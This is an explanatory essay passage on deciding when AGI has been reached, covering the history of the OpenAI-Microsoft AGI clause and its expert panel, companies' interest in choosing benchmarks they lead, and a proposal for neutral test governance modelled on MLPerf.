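OpenAI and Microsoft once needed a way to decide whether AGI had been achieved, because Microsoft would then lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI's public definition, based on economically valuable work, was too vague to settle a dispute with so much money at stake. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more measurable test, under which AGI would be achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of earning its earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion. This threshold is clear, but it depends on commercial success as well as the systems' abilities.

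In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran until 2030. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, which is a good reason to have outsiders decide. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or give the criteria they would use.

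The arrangement lasted six months. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, the payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and the published terms leave nothing for a panel to decide. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies.

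A panel can settle a dispute between two parties who have promised to accept its ruling, but this one would have had less authority over everyone else. Its members would also still have had to choose a concept of AGI, a comparison group and a pass mark. OpenAI and Microsoft found it simpler to replace the panel's verdict with dates and a cap on payments, which don't require a theory of intelligence.

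### Companies with a stake in the result

Developers prefer tests on which they do well, and they can benefit from choosing those tests without falsifying anything. Suppose five companies have equally good models, and luck and small specialisms decide which company leads each test. Each company then has a 67% chance of leading at least one of five unrelated tests, and an 89% chance with ten. A company that leads any test can truthfully announce that it came first, and call that test the best measure of general intelligence.

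The same interest can affect the design of tests. DeepMind has proposed a definition, a protocol and a contest for measuring AGI, and it also builds models that others would judge by them. Its list of ten faculties does not obviously favour Google's models, and a company with its own psychologists and models may well design a better test than outsiders could. But rivals have little reason to accept a standard that DeepMind controls. A claim to have reached AGI may attract investors and customers, but a company that expects the claim to bring stricter regulation might prefer a test that its models fail.

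Excluding AI companies isn't practical, because testers need access to their systems and often their help in running them. It would be better to let the companies criticise the rules and inspect one another's results, as in MLPerf, but have people with no stake in any model choose the tasks and set the pass mark. Everyone would have to commit to the full set of tests before seeing the scores. When the tasks needed replacing, the designers could draw new ones by the same rules and check that they were as hard for people as the old ones, so that the pass mark stayed comparable.

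Companies would need a reason to accept these conditions. Chipmakers take part in MLPerf because customers compare the results before buying machines. AI customers can usually compare models on their own work, and the best-known contract that depended on a judgment that AGI had been reached no longer does. A law that imposed duties on AGI developers would give companies a reason to take part, but it would also give every developer a much stronger interest in where the pass mark was set.
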